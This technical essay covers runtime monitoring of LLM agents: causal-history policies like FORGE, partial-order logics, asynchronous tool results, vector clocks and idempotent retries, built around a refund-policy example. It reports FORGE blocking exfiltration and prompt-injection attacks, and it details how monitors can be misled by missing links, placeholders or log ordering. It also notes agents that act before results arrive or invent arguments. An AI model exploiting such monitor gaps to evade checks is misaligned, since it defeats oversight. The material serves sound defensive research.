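The first two lines follow chains of dependencies of any length. The third marks an action as checked if the result of an identity check is somewhere in its past, and the fourth denies any refund without this mark. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so a refund needs positive evidence of a check. A real policy would also require that the check succeeded and concerned the same customer.

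If the model requests the check and the refund in one turn, FORGE denies the refund, whichever call the log lists first. FORGE links each call to the message that requested it, and links that message to everything in the history the model was given. That history contains no result from the check. If the agent waits for the result before requesting the refund, the policy allows it.

FORGE wraps the functions that call the model and run the tools, so it can record these links and stop an action before it takes effect. It decides only after the policy engine has received the action's whole recorded past. After a denial, the agent gets an explanation and can try again.

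Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE in several settings, with these results.

| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got an agent to send out secret data | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unapproved queries to a US drug-label database, 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
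| AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The drug-label test is the closest to rule 1, because an agent needs an approval in its own past before it may query the database. The agents answered correctly in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE, but the average time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because FORGE blocked their first attempts and they had to get approval. The monitor itself took a median of less than one millisecond per decision in the customer-service tests. The drop in completed AgentDojo tasks is a much bigger drawback than the delay, and it comes from a policy that also blocks many legitimate actions.

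These results show that a monitor can enforce rules about causal history in working agents, but not how often a graph gives a better verdict than a list, because none of the tests checked the same rules on both. Completing a task is also weak evidence that an agent followed the required order. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up product data before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those trials still received full marks.

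### Missing and false dependencies

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts faithfully describe the events and their dependencies. An agent's code could break the first condition by opening a network connection that FORGE doesn't wrap. A function that starts concurrent tasks internally could break the second, because FORGE might decide before recording what those tasks did.

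Palumbo and colleagues call extra links conservative because they may cause more blocking, and warn that missing links hide part of the run from the policy. This is correct for a rule that denies an email if secret data is in its past. The effects are reversed for rule 1, where a link to a check is a reason to allow the refund, so an extra link can wrongly allow a refund and a missing link can wrongly block one.

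| Rule | If a dependency is missing | If a dependency is false |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE: no email with secret data in its past | May allow a leak | May block a harmless email |
| FORGE: no refund without a check in its past | May block a legitimate refund | May allow an unchecked refund |
| LTrL: no refund while a check is still to come | May flag a run in which the check came first | May pass a run in which the refund came first |

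Suppose the agent's software replaces a long history with a summary, and the monitor doesn't link the summary to the messages it came from. FORGE would then block a refund even though the check had succeeded, and might let the agent email a secret from the summary. If the monitor instead links every event to the next one in the log, and the check returns just before the software sends the refund, the refund would appear to depend on a result the model hadn't read.

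A link can overstate influence without affecting rule 1, because the check still came first even if the model ignored its result. The dangerous links are those that record an order the run didn't have. To safely handle both rules that require an earlier event and rules that forbid one, a policy could keep two relations, one for certain dependencies and one for possible ones. The first kind of rule would use the certain dependencies, and the second would use the possible ones.

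*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also turns an agent's run into Datalog facts and rules, but it represents uncertainty differently, by giving the basic facts probabilities instead of treating them all as certain.

### What each approach can express

| | Ordinary formula that passes the invariance test | LTrL | Datalog in FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules it can express | Order-invariant rules of ordinary temporal logic | The same rules | Conditions on the next action, its past and related data |
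| What someone must record or declare | A log and an independence relation | A log and an independence relation | Events, their dependencies and the data the rules use |
| Tested on agents in these papers | No | No | Yes |

Datalog makes it easy to compare customers or add up amounts. LTrL uses a fixed, finite set of actions. Thiagarajan and Walukiewicz warn that adding facts about the current state can make the logic undecidable unless those facts respect the independence relation.

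FORGE only decides whether a proposed action may run, so it can't directly enforce rule 2, which requires an email after every refund. One solution is to block a later action until the agent has done what the rule requires. Palumbo and colleagues do this for a coding agent, which may not publish its code until a passing security scan has followed every edit. Each edit has to be in the scan's past, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by running the scan before the edit.

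A rule that checks only an action's past can't fully enforce Rule 3, which allows at most one refund. If the agent requests two refunds in one turn, neither is in the other's past, so the rule would allow both. A Datalog rule could search all recorded events instead. However, FORGE only guarantees that the action's own past is complete when it decides on the action, so the verdict might depend on whether FORGE had recorded the other refund yet. LTrL doesn't have this problem if both refunds count as the same action, because every action depends on itself.

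### Are these rules harder to write?

People may find rules about partial orders harder to write than rules about sequences, and they could easily make a mistake with rule 1. Its usual formula, translated literally into LTrL, is (¬⟨*r*⟩tt) U ⟨*v*⟩tt, which looks like "no refund until the check". But ⟨*v*⟩tt only means that a check can come next, which is already true at ∅. The running example therefore satisfies the formula immediately, although nothing made the refund wait. It also satisfies the reverse formula, "no check until the refund".

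Rule writers also have less of a standard to learn, because partial orders have no canonical temporal logic comparable to the usual one for sequences, as Bollig, Fortin and Gastin (2018) point out in *Gossiping in Message-Passing Systems*. The logic they study includes an operator for finding a concurrent event, which a rule writer could use to forbid refunds that overlap with checks. Walukiewicz suggests that rules about configurations may be easier to write than rules about single events. Leucker is unsure whether compact LTrL formulas are easier or harder to read than ordinary ones.

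Palumbo and colleagues provide some evidence of how hard it is to write formal rules in general. They had a language model translate an airline's written policy into Datalog five times, and ran each version on 15 simulated conversations that the model hadn't used to develop the rules. Agents completed all 15 tasks under two of the versions and under a policy written by hand, but only 10 under the worst version.

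Seven of the eight failures involved the same cancellation task. The main mistake was requiring a covered reason, such as illness, for every cancellation, when the airline required one only for cancellations based on travel insurance. All five versions had matched a model judge on every decision in the recordings used to write them, but those recordings contained no cancellation that the airline should have allowed.

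A rule about sequences could contain the same mistake, so the experiment doesn't show whether partial orders make rules harder to write. The Datalog version of rule 1 is arguably no harder to understand than the temporal formula, since it denies a refund that has no check in its past. Rule writers could also choose from templates such as Declare's Precedence and leave the translation to software, but they would still have to say which event they mean by "check".

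## Late results and what the agent could know

A company that forbids refunds before an identity check may mean that the check must finish before the money goes out, or that the agent must read the result before deciding to pay. An agent that waits for every result satisfies both versions or neither. But several recent systems let the agent keep working during a call and give it the result later. If the agent decides to pay before reading the result, and the check finishes before the money goes out, the refund satisfies the first version and breaks the second.

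### Continuing with a placeholder

The usual interface for tool calls requires a result directly after each call, so the model can't write more until the tool finishes. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, avoid this wait with AsyncFC, a layer of software between the model and its tools. When the model emits a call, AsyncFC starts the tool in the background and immediately returns a future, a placeholder for the pending result. The interface accepts the placeholder as the result, so the model can keep writing while the tool runs.

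The model can pass a future as an argument to a later call, and AsyncFC holds that call until the value exists. To read the value directly, the model can call `await_future` and wait. Between turns, AsyncFC also adds messages to the conversation that give the value of each finished future.

By default, AsyncFC runs the tools one at a time, in the order the model called them, while the model keeps writing. Tools run at the same time only if the developer declares what each one reads and writes, much as in Kovalenko and Redchych's simulated shop. If a call fails, AsyncFC cancels the later calls that depend on it.

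The time that overlap can save depends on how long the model spends writing (*M*), the total time of all the tool calls (*T*), and the time taken by the longest chain of calls in which each must wait for the one before it (*C*). A run takes *M* + *T* without overlap, and the larger of *M* and *C* with perfect overlap. Suppose the model writes for 6 seconds, the identity check takes 4 seconds, the refund 2 and the email 1. The run takes 13 seconds without overlap. If the only required wait is the email's for the refund, the longest chain is the 4-second identity check, and the run could take as little as 6 seconds.

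The measured gains are smaller.

| Test | Model | Speedup | Accuracy without AsyncFC | Accuracy with AsyncFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (fixing software bugs) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.40× | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several steps) | GPT-4o | 1.24× | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| BFCL v3 (tool use over several turns), with 10 seconds added to each call | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.17× | 62.0% | 65.3% |

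On web searches with real delays, the speedup was 1.26×. No change in accuracy was statistically significant. For the web searches and HotpotQA, Feng and colleagues paired unrelated tasks so that some work could overlap. An agent with a single chain of dependent calls would gain less. On SWE-bench Lite, running each turn's calls in parallel gave a speedup of only 1.04×, so most of the gain came from letting the model continue.

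These scores measure whether the agent completed its task, and an agent can do that even if it acted before receiving a result it should have waited for. Feng and colleagues recommend AsyncFC for actions such as booking tickets and sending emails, where the model doesn't need the result to continue. Companies are likely to want rules about these same actions.

A monitor can also wrongly count the placeholder as a result. The rule "no refund request until the check has returned" would then pass when the placeholder enters the transcript, before the actual result arrives. A monitor for AsyncFC therefore has to distinguish a future from the value that later replaces it.

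*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) delivers results even earlier, by interrupting the model as soon as a tool finishes. The system is for voice assistants and starts calls before the user has finished speaking. Tools that only read data run immediately. Calls that change something wait for a commit point, when the user has finished and the model has stopped revising its plan. With cloud models, this made agents 1.3 to 1.7 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy. If the user's next words make a call pointless, the system discards any result that hasn't yet reached the model. An identity check can therefore finish without its result ever reaching the model.

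### Handles and polling

AsyncFC hides the delay inside the agent's own software. With the Model Context Protocol's Tasks extension, a server can instead reveal the delay by answering a tool call with a handle, which identifies the work in progress. The agent's software (the client) then polls, checking the status periodically until the result is ready.

Before the Model Context Protocol added Tasks, developers could build something similar from three ordinary tools that start a job, report its status and fetch its result. But the model then had to poll for the status itself, which the original proposal for Tasks describes as expensive, and as unreliable because only the prompt makes the model poll. The protocol's version of November 25, 2025 therefore included Tasks as an experimental part of its core and left the polling to the client.

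That design lasted eight months. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) identifies three problems with it. Client and server had to declare their support at several levels, a request for more input still needed a blocking connection, and a list of tasks could reveal one client's work to another. The version of July 28, 2026 moved Tasks out of the core and into an optional extension, according to that day's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The release candidate announcement explained that production use had led to so much redesign that Tasks fit better as an extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The proposal for the move calls the core version a stopgap, and the protocol's maintainers intend to return Tasks to the core once the extension is stable and widely used.

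Under the November version, the client asked for a task when it made the call. Now the client only declares that it supports tasks, and the server decides for each call whether to return a result or a task handle. The same tool may therefore return its result immediately on one call and late on the next, so the log has to record which happened.

Polling creates a delay between when the work finishes and when anyone on the agent's side finds out. In an example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification, the server suggests polling every 5 seconds. At that interval, if an identity check finishes 1 second after a poll, the client won't find out for another 4 seconds. Each response includes the time when the server last updated the task, so a log can include both that time and the time when the client found out, though the two come from different clocks.

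A client may also do all the polling itself and give the model only the final result, so a handle in the network log doesn't show that the model carried on working. Servers can also push status updates if the client subscribes to them. The Model Context Protocol project's list of clients mentions a newer Events extension that delivers events by polling, by push or through a web address that the client provides. The project's *Triggers and Events Charter* calls for such notifications to come with guarantees about their order, which would make logs of them easier to interpret.

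### How models cope with delays

In *AsyncTool*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can keep track of results that haven't arrived. They took 358 tool-use tasks from two existing benchmarks, checked them by hand, and combined them into 712 instances of two or three tasks each. The calls within a task have to follow a fixed order, but the tasks are independent of one another. After each call, the environment returns a notice that the result isn't available yet, and the model can either wait or work on another task.

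The benchmark scores single calls, single tasks and whole instances. An instance counts as solved only if every task in it has the right sequence of calls and the right final state. GPT-4.1 did best of the 19 models.

| Model | Right tool (F1) | Single tasks solved | Whole instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2 | 67.1% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1 | 62.1% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 60.7% | 31.3% |
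| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 86.1 | 56.2% | 28.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 12.5% | 1.3% |

The scores for whole instances would be low even without delays. A model that solves each task 67% of the time, independently of the others, solves both of two tasks 45% of the time and all of three tasks 30% of the time. However, Shi and colleagues compared delayed with immediate results and found that delays lowered scores to varying degrees.

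The weaker models often made the next call in a task before the result it depended on had arrived, and sometimes invented the missing arguments. An agent that did this with rule 1 would issue a refund assuming the check would succeed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake. AsyncFC's better results may also be partly due to its scheduler, which enforces dependencies that AsyncTool leaves to the model.

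### Happened before, or known before

When results come late, rule 1 has two versions. In one, the check must have taken effect before the refund went out. In the other, the agent must have known the result of the check when it decided to pay. If a service sends its result only after it has finished, an agent that knows the result can be sure that the check has taken effect, but a check can also take effect without the agent knowing.

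This can happen even under AsyncFC's cautious default, which has the same weakness as running a batch in order. The check finishes before the refund starts, but the model has already requested the refund with only a placeholder for the check's result. A negative result isn't an error, so it doesn't cancel the refund.

The version a rule needs depends on its purpose. In Khan's test, live traffic needed a database to exist, whether or not the model knew it did. An identity check protects a company only if its result can stop the refund. Either the agent must know the result before it decides, or software must read the result and be able to hold back the refund.

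If several agents work together, a rule about knowledge must also specify whose knowledge counts. Suppose one agent, the Checker, verifies identities, and another, the Payer, issues refunds. The Payer may refund Ana only if the latest status of her check is "cleared". The Checker sends three updates, and the network delays some of them.

| Event | Sent at second | Arrives at second |
|---|---|---|
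| Checker reports "pending" | 1 | 5 |
| Checker reports "cleared" | 2 | 3 |
| Checker reports "flagged" | 4 | 8 |

The Payer decides to refund Ana at second 6. Three reasonable logs give three different answers about her status at that moment.

| Log | Entries up to the decision | Latest status | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by sending time | pending, cleared, flagged | Flagged | The Payer refunded a suspect customer |
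| Sorted by arrival time | cleared, pending | Pending | The Payer didn't wait for the check |
| Kept by the Payer, in the Checker's order | pending, cleared | Cleared | The Payer followed the rule |

Sorting the log by sending time shows what the Checker had reported by second 6, while the Payer's own log shows what the Payer could have known. Sorting by arrival time shows neither, because the "pending" update was already out of date when it arrived. The Payer can put the two updates back in the Checker's order only if the messages include information about their order.

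### A test failure in transit

Benedikt Bollig designed Causal Past Logic for rules about what an agent could have known. The main example in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* is a team of agents that reviews code changes. An Orchestrator sends a patch to a TestRunner and a Security agent, which work at the same time and report to a Committer. The Orchestrator also sends the Committer a proposal to merge the patch, and the Committer then decides whether to merge it.

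The TestRunner may keep testing after its first report. In Bollig's scenario, the required tests pass and the report reaches the Committer. A further test then fails, but the report of that failure is still in transit when the Committer receives the proposal and decides. A monitor that processes a log sorted by sending time would reach the failure before the decision and block the merge. The Committer's check has only the passing report, so it allows the merge.

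The part of the Committer's rule that concerns the tests is:

@TestRunner.*candidate* = *candidate*
∧ @TestRunner((*status* ≠ failed ∧ *status* ≠ pending) S *status* = passed)

The Committer's rule has a matching part for the Security agent. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has these operators:

| Operator | Meaning at an event *x* of some agent |
|---|---|
| Y φ ("previous") | φ held at the same agent's previous event |
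| φ S ψ ("since") | ψ holds at *x* or held at an earlier event of the same agent, and φ has held at all of that agent's events since then |
| @A(φ) | φ held at the latest event of agent A that is visible from *x* |
| @A.*y* | The value of variable *y* at that event of A |

An event of A is visible from *x* if it is *x* itself or happened before *x* in Lamport's sense. "Previous" and "since" follow a single agent's events, which are always ordered, so the formula never depends on how a log interleaves different agents.

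The second line of the rule requires a pass with no failure or fresh start after it. Here is its value after some possible TestRunner histories.

| Statuses so far | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|
| pending, passed | Yes |
| pending, passed, checking | Yes |
| pending, passed, checking, failed | No |
| pending, passed, checking, failed, passed | Yes |
| pending, passed, pending | No |

The first line makes sure the tests are for the version the Committer is about to merge. When the TestRunner starts on a new version, it changes the candidate and sets the status to "pending" in a single event, so a pass for the old version can't count for the new one.

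Rules that forbid something need care in this logic because @TestRunner(φ) is false for every φ if the Committer has received no information about the TestRunner. The rule "merge unless the tests have failed", written ¬@TestRunner(*status* = failed), therefore allows a merge before the Committer has any information about the tests. Requiring that the tests have passed avoids this problem.

"Since" also has to go inside the @ operator. Outside it, "since" is evaluated over the deciding agent's own events, so it can miss a failure that the TestRunner recorded between two messages. GPT-6 Astra made this mistake in one of three runs when Bollig asked it to write a workflow with a similar condition. Its own tests exposed the error, and the final versions from all three runs were correct on all 27 possible histories of three updates.

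### Vector clocks

To evaluate such a rule, an agent has to know which events of the other agents are visible to it. It keeps a vector clock, which has one counter per agent and shows how many of each agent's events are in its causal past. Next to the clock, it keeps a table with the values that the rules need from each agent's latest visible event. Every message carries a copy of the sender's clock and table. When a message arrives, the receiver does the following:

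1. It compares the two clocks. For each agent whose counter is higher in the message, it copies that agent's row from the message's table.
2. It sets each counter to the larger of the two values.
3. It adds 1 to its own counter, because receiving a message is also an event.
4. It evaluates the rules and stores the results in its own row.

In the refund example, each status change and each message sent counts as one event. The Checker therefore sends "pending" as its second event, "cleared" as its fourth and "flagged" as its sixth. The clocks below list the Checker's counter first, then the Payer's.

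| Second | Event at the Payer | Clock in the message | Payer's clock afterwards | Checker's status in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Receives "cleared" | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | Cleared |
| 5 | Receives "pending" | (2, 0) | (4, 2) | Cleared |
| 6 | Decides to refund | | (4, 3) | Cleared |
| 7 | Issues the refund | | (4, 4) | Cleared |
| 8 | Receives "flagged" | (6, 0) | (6, 5) | Flagged |

At second 5, the message's counter for the Checker is 2, but the Payer's counter for the Checker is already 4, so the Payer keeps its newer row. If it had stored whichever status arrived last, it would have had "pending" when it decided. Each message carries the whole table, so an update can also reach the Payer through a third agent.

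The table contains truth values as well as variables. The TestRunner evaluates "a pass, with no failure or fresh start since" at each of its own events and sends the result as a single bit, so the Committer doesn't need the TestRunner's history. The TestRunner doesn't need to store that history either, because φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous event.

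Bollig proves that this method is correct. Immediately after an agent processes an event, its computed value for each rule matches the value that the logic's definition gives at that event. The proof goes through the events in any order that respects causality and shows that the clock and table are correct after each one. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem. The verified model covers the logic and the update procedure but not the Python code that runs them, which could still contain mistakes. The theorem also assumes that every message carries its clock and table. If the Payer learned Ana's status from a shared database that doesn't pass them on, the monitor wouldn't count the Checker's update as visible.

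For the code-review rule, the monitor took 0.047 milliseconds for a local event, 0.069 for sending and 0.072 for receiving, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. These times are negligible next to a model call that takes seconds, but they leave out encoding and transmitting the extra data. Messages grow with the number of agents because each agent has a row in the table. In a test with a different rule, going from 2 agents to 32 increased the data per message from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

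### Merging code that has failed a test

In Bollig's scenario, the Committer merges code that has already failed a test, and the rule permits it. If the rule is meant to keep broken code out, this looks like a serious defect.

But no check that the Committer makes alone could do better. Suppose that in a second run the further test passes and its report is delayed in the same way. The Committer receives exactly the same messages before its decision in both runs, so any check based on those messages that blocked the merge in the first run would also block it in the second, where nothing is wrong. Checking the log sorted by sending time gives a different result only because that log combines both agents' records. A central monitor could use such a log to stop the merge only if the failure report reached the monitor in time and the Committer waited for the monitor's approval.

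To exclude the case, the Committer therefore needs the TestRunner to confirm that it has finished, or to guarantee that it will start no more tests until the merge is done. A reply that no test has failed so far isn't enough, because a test might fail while the reply is in transit. The Committer has to wait for the remaining tests and for the messages in both directions, and it may wait forever if the TestRunner crashes.

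The Tasks extension provides a simple barrier for a single call. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* overview, a task that is completed, failed or cancelled never changes its state again. If an agent waits for "completed" before reading the result, no later report from the same task can supersede it, though a new check might still find something. In the earlier timing example, waiting for the check means that all three calls run in sequence, which raises the minimum time from 6 seconds to 7.

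Whether this is worth it depends on how easily someone can undo the action. A team can revert a merge when the failure report arrives, so it might accept Bollig's rule and add a second one that requires the revert. Money sent to the wrong person is harder to recover, so a barrier is more attractive for refunds. An auditor who wants to know whether broken code was merged needs a different rule based on what actually happened, and records from both agents to check it.

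### Calls still open when the log ends

Some results haven't arrived when the log ends. The rule "every request gets a result", or G(request → F result), has the same form as rule 2, so it is "not yet decided" while a call is open. The end of a session normally decides it, because no more results will arrive.

A task can outlive the session. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification advises clients to store task identifiers permanently so that they can resume polling after a crash or restart. If the log ends with an open handle, the result may be missing only because recording stopped too early. The monitor should keep the verdict "not yet decided" and list the open handles.

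A monitor that pairs each request with its response would make the opposite mistake. Under the protocol, the handle is the response to the tool call, so the request seems to have its result immediately. The real result comes later, in the response to a poll, and only the task identifier connects it to the original call.

| Last entry about the task | Has the request got its result? |
|---|---|
| "Working" or "input required" | Not yet decided |
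| "Completed" | Yes, though the result may be an error from the tool |
| "Failed" | No, only an error from the protocol |
| "Cancelled" | No |
| Server acknowledged a request to cancel | Not yet decided |
| Server reports that the task has expired | No, and polling won't produce one |

A handle stays open after a request to cancel, because the server only has to acknowledge the request and may finish the work anyway. The client is allowed to forget the task once it has asked to cancel, so some logs will contain no later entry about it. Tasks can also have a time limit, after which the server may mark them as failed and delete them. A task without a limit can stay open indefinitely. A company that needs a definite verdict can add a deadline to its rule, such as "every request gets a result within an hour". An hour without a result is then a violation, even if a result arrives later. This verdict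 only covers whether the result arrived in time, and the work may still have taken effect without the client finding out.

An open handle can leave other rules undecided too. Suppose the agent requests a refund, receives a handle, sends the confirmation email and ends the session. The email follows the request, so rule 2 holds if it is about requests. If it is about the refund's effect, we can't tell from the log whether it holds, because the money may go out after the confirmation email.

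## Repeated calls and what idempotency guarantees

If an agent repeats a refund request after a timeout, the log violates rule 3 ("at most one refund"), even if the customer received the money only once.

### Operations, attempts and effects

An operation is one intended action, such as refunding Ana 60 euros for a broken lamp. An attempt is one request to perform that operation, and an effect is a change the attempt makes in the world. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* distinguishes these three and also labels each attempt "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown" according to what the agent's software knows about its outcome. An "unknown" attempt may or may not have had an effect.

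Rule 3 can get a different verdict depending on which of the three it counts.

| What happened | Operations | Attempts | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first request got lost, and the agent sent it again | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The first refund went through but the response got lost, and the second attempt paid Ana again | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The agent sent one request, and the network delivered it twice | 1 | 1 | 2 |
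| The agent forgot the first refund and decided on another, but the service rejected it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The rule holds wherever the count is 1. A log with one entry per attempt looks the same in the first two rows, although Ana received twice as much money in the second. In the third row, the log contains a single successful refund, so even a careful reader would have no reason to suspect a problem.

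Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, counts the effects that took place separately from those that remain at the end. If the shop pays Ana twice and then takes one payment back, two refunds took place and one remains. Li counts this as a duplicate, because undoing a payment doesn't change the fact that it happened.

A company should count effects if it wants to limit how much money leaves its account, and operations if it wants to know whether the agent made a bad decision.

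### What "idempotent" means

Let *f*(*x*) be the state a call leaves when it starts from state *x*. The call is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*, so repeating it immediately changes nothing more. Setting a spending limit to 500 is idempotent, because the limit is 500 after one call and after two. Deleting record 7 is also idempotent. Charging a card 60 euros isn't, because if *x* is the total charged so far, *f*(*x*) = *x* + 60 and *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *x* + 120. Appending a line to a file isn't idempotent either, because doing it twice leaves two copies of the line.

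Idempotent calls can still do serious damage. In Kovalenko and Redchych's simulated office and shop, cancelling an order is idempotent but irreversible, while adding an item to a cart is not idempotent but is easy to undo.

The definition concerns the state a call leaves behind, not the response it returns. A second attempt to delete record 7 may return "not found", which an agent could mistake for a sign that the deletion failed. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the web's standard for requests and responses, likewise defines an idempotent method by the effect the client intended, so the server may still log every request and give different responses. GET, PUT and DELETE, which read, replace and delete a resource, are idempotent, but POST, which many services use to create things such as payments, is not. A client may automatically repeat an idempotent request after a connection failure,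 but shouldn't automatically repeat any other kind unless it can tell that this is safe.

### When a late repeat undoes a newer change

The idempotency equation *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) covers a repeated call only when no other call takes effect in between. If one does, the result also depends on whether the two calls commute, meaning that they leave the same state in either order. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* notes that a call can be idempotent without being commutative, or commutative without being idempotent.

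| Call | Idempotent? | Commutes with |
|---|---|---|
| Add the tag "VIP" to a customer | Yes | Adding the tag "new" |
| Set the limit to 500 | Yes | Not with setting it to 100 |
| Add 60 to a balance | No | Adding 50 |
| Append a line to a file | No | Not with appending a different line |

Suppose an agent manages a company card. It sends a call to set the spending limit to 500, gets no response for 30 seconds, and repeats the call successfully. It then decides that 500 is too high and sets the limit to 100. The first call, delayed in transit, arrives after that and sets the limit back to 500.

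| Second | In the log | At the card service | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Set limit to 500 | | Old value |
| 30 | Timeout | | Old value |
| 31 | Set limit to 500, confirmed | Second attempt takes effect | 500 |
| 40 | Set limit to 100, confirmed | New limit takes effect | 100 |
| 45 | | First attempt takes effect | 500 |

The log ends with a confirmed limit of 100, but the real limit is 500. A monitor for the rule "the last limit is at most 100" would report that the run complied.

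Each call is idempotent. Let *f* set the limit to 500 and *g* set it to 100. The agent wanted *g*(*f*(*x*)) = 100, but the service computed *f*(*g*(*f*(*x*))) = 500. If *f* and *g* commuted, we could move the late repeat next to the original:

*f*(*g*(*f*(*x*))) = *g*(*f*(*f*(*x*))) = *g*(*f*(*x*)).

A late repeat does no harm if the call is idempotent and commutes with everything that took effect in between. For example, an agent can safely repeat a call that adds a tag if it only added other tags in the meantime. But if the agent deletes a record and then recreates it, a late repeat of the deletion removes the new record.

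### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label the client sends with every attempt at the same operation, so the service can recognize a repeat. Pat Helland's 2012 essay *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition* illustrates the idea with a bank withdrawal. Withdrawing money isn't idempotent, but it becomes idempotent if each withdrawal has its own number and the bank skips any number it has already processed.

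To see what a key adds, let the service's state be a pair (*x*, *K*), where *K* is the set of keys it has already used. A call with key *k* then does the following:

- If *k* is not in *K*, the state becomes (*f*(*x*), *K* ∪ {*k*}).
- If *k* is in *K*, the state stays (*x*, *K*).

Any later attempt with the same key *k* changes nothing as long as *k* is still in *K*, whatever other calls have taken effect since. This guarantee is stronger than idempotence, which covers only an immediate repeat. It also works for calls that aren't idempotent on their own, such as charges.

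The payment company Stripe lets clients choose their own idempotency keys and recommends long random strings. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of its API saves the response to the first request with a given key and returns it for every repeat. This includes server errors, so an agent that keeps retrying with that key will keep getting the old error. Stripe doesn't save a response if the request fails validation or conflicts with another request that is still running, so the client can try again in those cases. In the second version, a retry with the same key doesn't repeat successful work, but Stripe tries to complete any work that failed and returns an updated response, which can differ from the first.

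### The spending limit with a key or a version number

A conditional write is another way to stop a late attempt. The service gives the card's settings a version number that goes up with every change, and each call includes the expected version. If the version doesn't match, the service rejects the call. HTTP supports this with the `If-Match` header.

Suppose the settings start at version 7. With idempotency keys, both attempts to set the limit to 500 carry key K1, and the call that sets it to 100 carries K2. With version checks, both attempts to set it to 500 require version 7, and the call that sets it to 100 requires version 8.

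| What reaches the service, in order | With keys | With version numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Second attempt to set 500 | K1 is new, so the limit becomes 500 | Version is 7, so the limit becomes 500 and the version 8 |
| Call to set 100 | K2 is new, so the limit becomes 100 | Version is 8, so the limit becomes 100 and the version 9 |
| First attempt to set 500 | The service has already used K1, so the limit stays 100 | Version is 9 and not 7, so the limit stays 100 |

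Both methods give the right limit here, but they give different results if the agent doesn't repeat the first call after the timeout and immediately sets the limit to 100 instead. With keys, the service hasn't seen K1 before when the first attempt arrives late, so the limit becomes 500. A key prevents one operation from taking effect twice, but it doesn't put two operations in order. With version numbers, both calls expect version 7. The call to set 100 arrives first and moves the settings to version 8, so the service rejects the late attempt.

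If a conditional write succeeds but its response is lost, the retry can fail. When the first attempt sets the limit to 500, the version changes from 7 to 8, so a second attempt that requires version 7 fails even though the limit is already what the agent wanted. The agent then has to read the settings again, and may not be able to tell whether its own call or someone else's made the change. Fielding allows a server to report success here if the requested change appears to be in place already. A conditional write also needs an existing record to compare with, which a new refund doesn't have. The service could use the version of the customer's order instead.

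### How keys fail

*The service deletes the key.* In the first version of its interface, Stripe may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it then treats a request with the same key as new. The billing company Chargebee keeps keys for only 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. If an agent resumes an interrupted session after an hour and repeats a payment, the key would still work at Stripe but not at Chargebee. A delayed attempt that arrives after the service has deleted its key can also take effect again.

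The client may also use a new key for the retry, which makes the two attempts look like separate operations. This can easily happen if the agent's software generates a random key for every tool call, because the model retries by emitting a new call. In a test by Li where every write accepted a key, all the remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry.

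One solution is to compute the key from the call's arguments. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) proposes that each tool's description list the fields that make up its key. If these fields were the order number and the amount, a retry in a later turn would get the same key. But if the shop owed Ana two refunds of 10 euros on one order, the second would also get that key, and the service would skip it. Adding a field for the reason for the refund would distinguish the two, but a retry would then get a different key if the model worded the reason differently.

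*The arguments change but the key doesn't.* Suppose the agent requests a 60-euro refund for Ana, times out, and notices that the amount should have been 50. If it sends the corrected request with the old key, a service that checks only the key would return the result of the 60-euro refund, and the agent might conclude that it had refunded 50. Stripe returns an error instead. Stripe's *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015) extended this error to requests with changed parameters. Previously, it applied only when a client reused a key for a different kind of request. The error keeps the agent from mistaking the old result for the new one, but the agent still has to find out what happened to the first request. If it just sends the corrected request with a new key, Ana may receive both refunds, a total of 110 euros.

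### Whether a monitor may delete repeats

A monitor could try to avoid false alarms by deleting repeated entries before checking a rule. The theory of stuttering shows when this is safe for adjacent entries. A sequence stutters if the same event occurs more than once in a row. Two sequences are equivalent up to stuttering if reducing each run of identical events to a single event makes them the same, as with *v r r e* and *v r e*.

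| Rule | *v r e* | *v r r e* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No refund before the check | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 2. Every refund is eventually followed by an email | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 3. At most one refund | Satisfied | Violated |
| 4. The email is the very next event after the refund | Satisfied | Violated |

The formulas for rules 3 and 4 contain X ("next"), and the other two don't. Doron Peled and Thomas Wilke proved in 1997 that a rule of linear temporal logic is insensitive to stuttering exactly when it can be written without "next".

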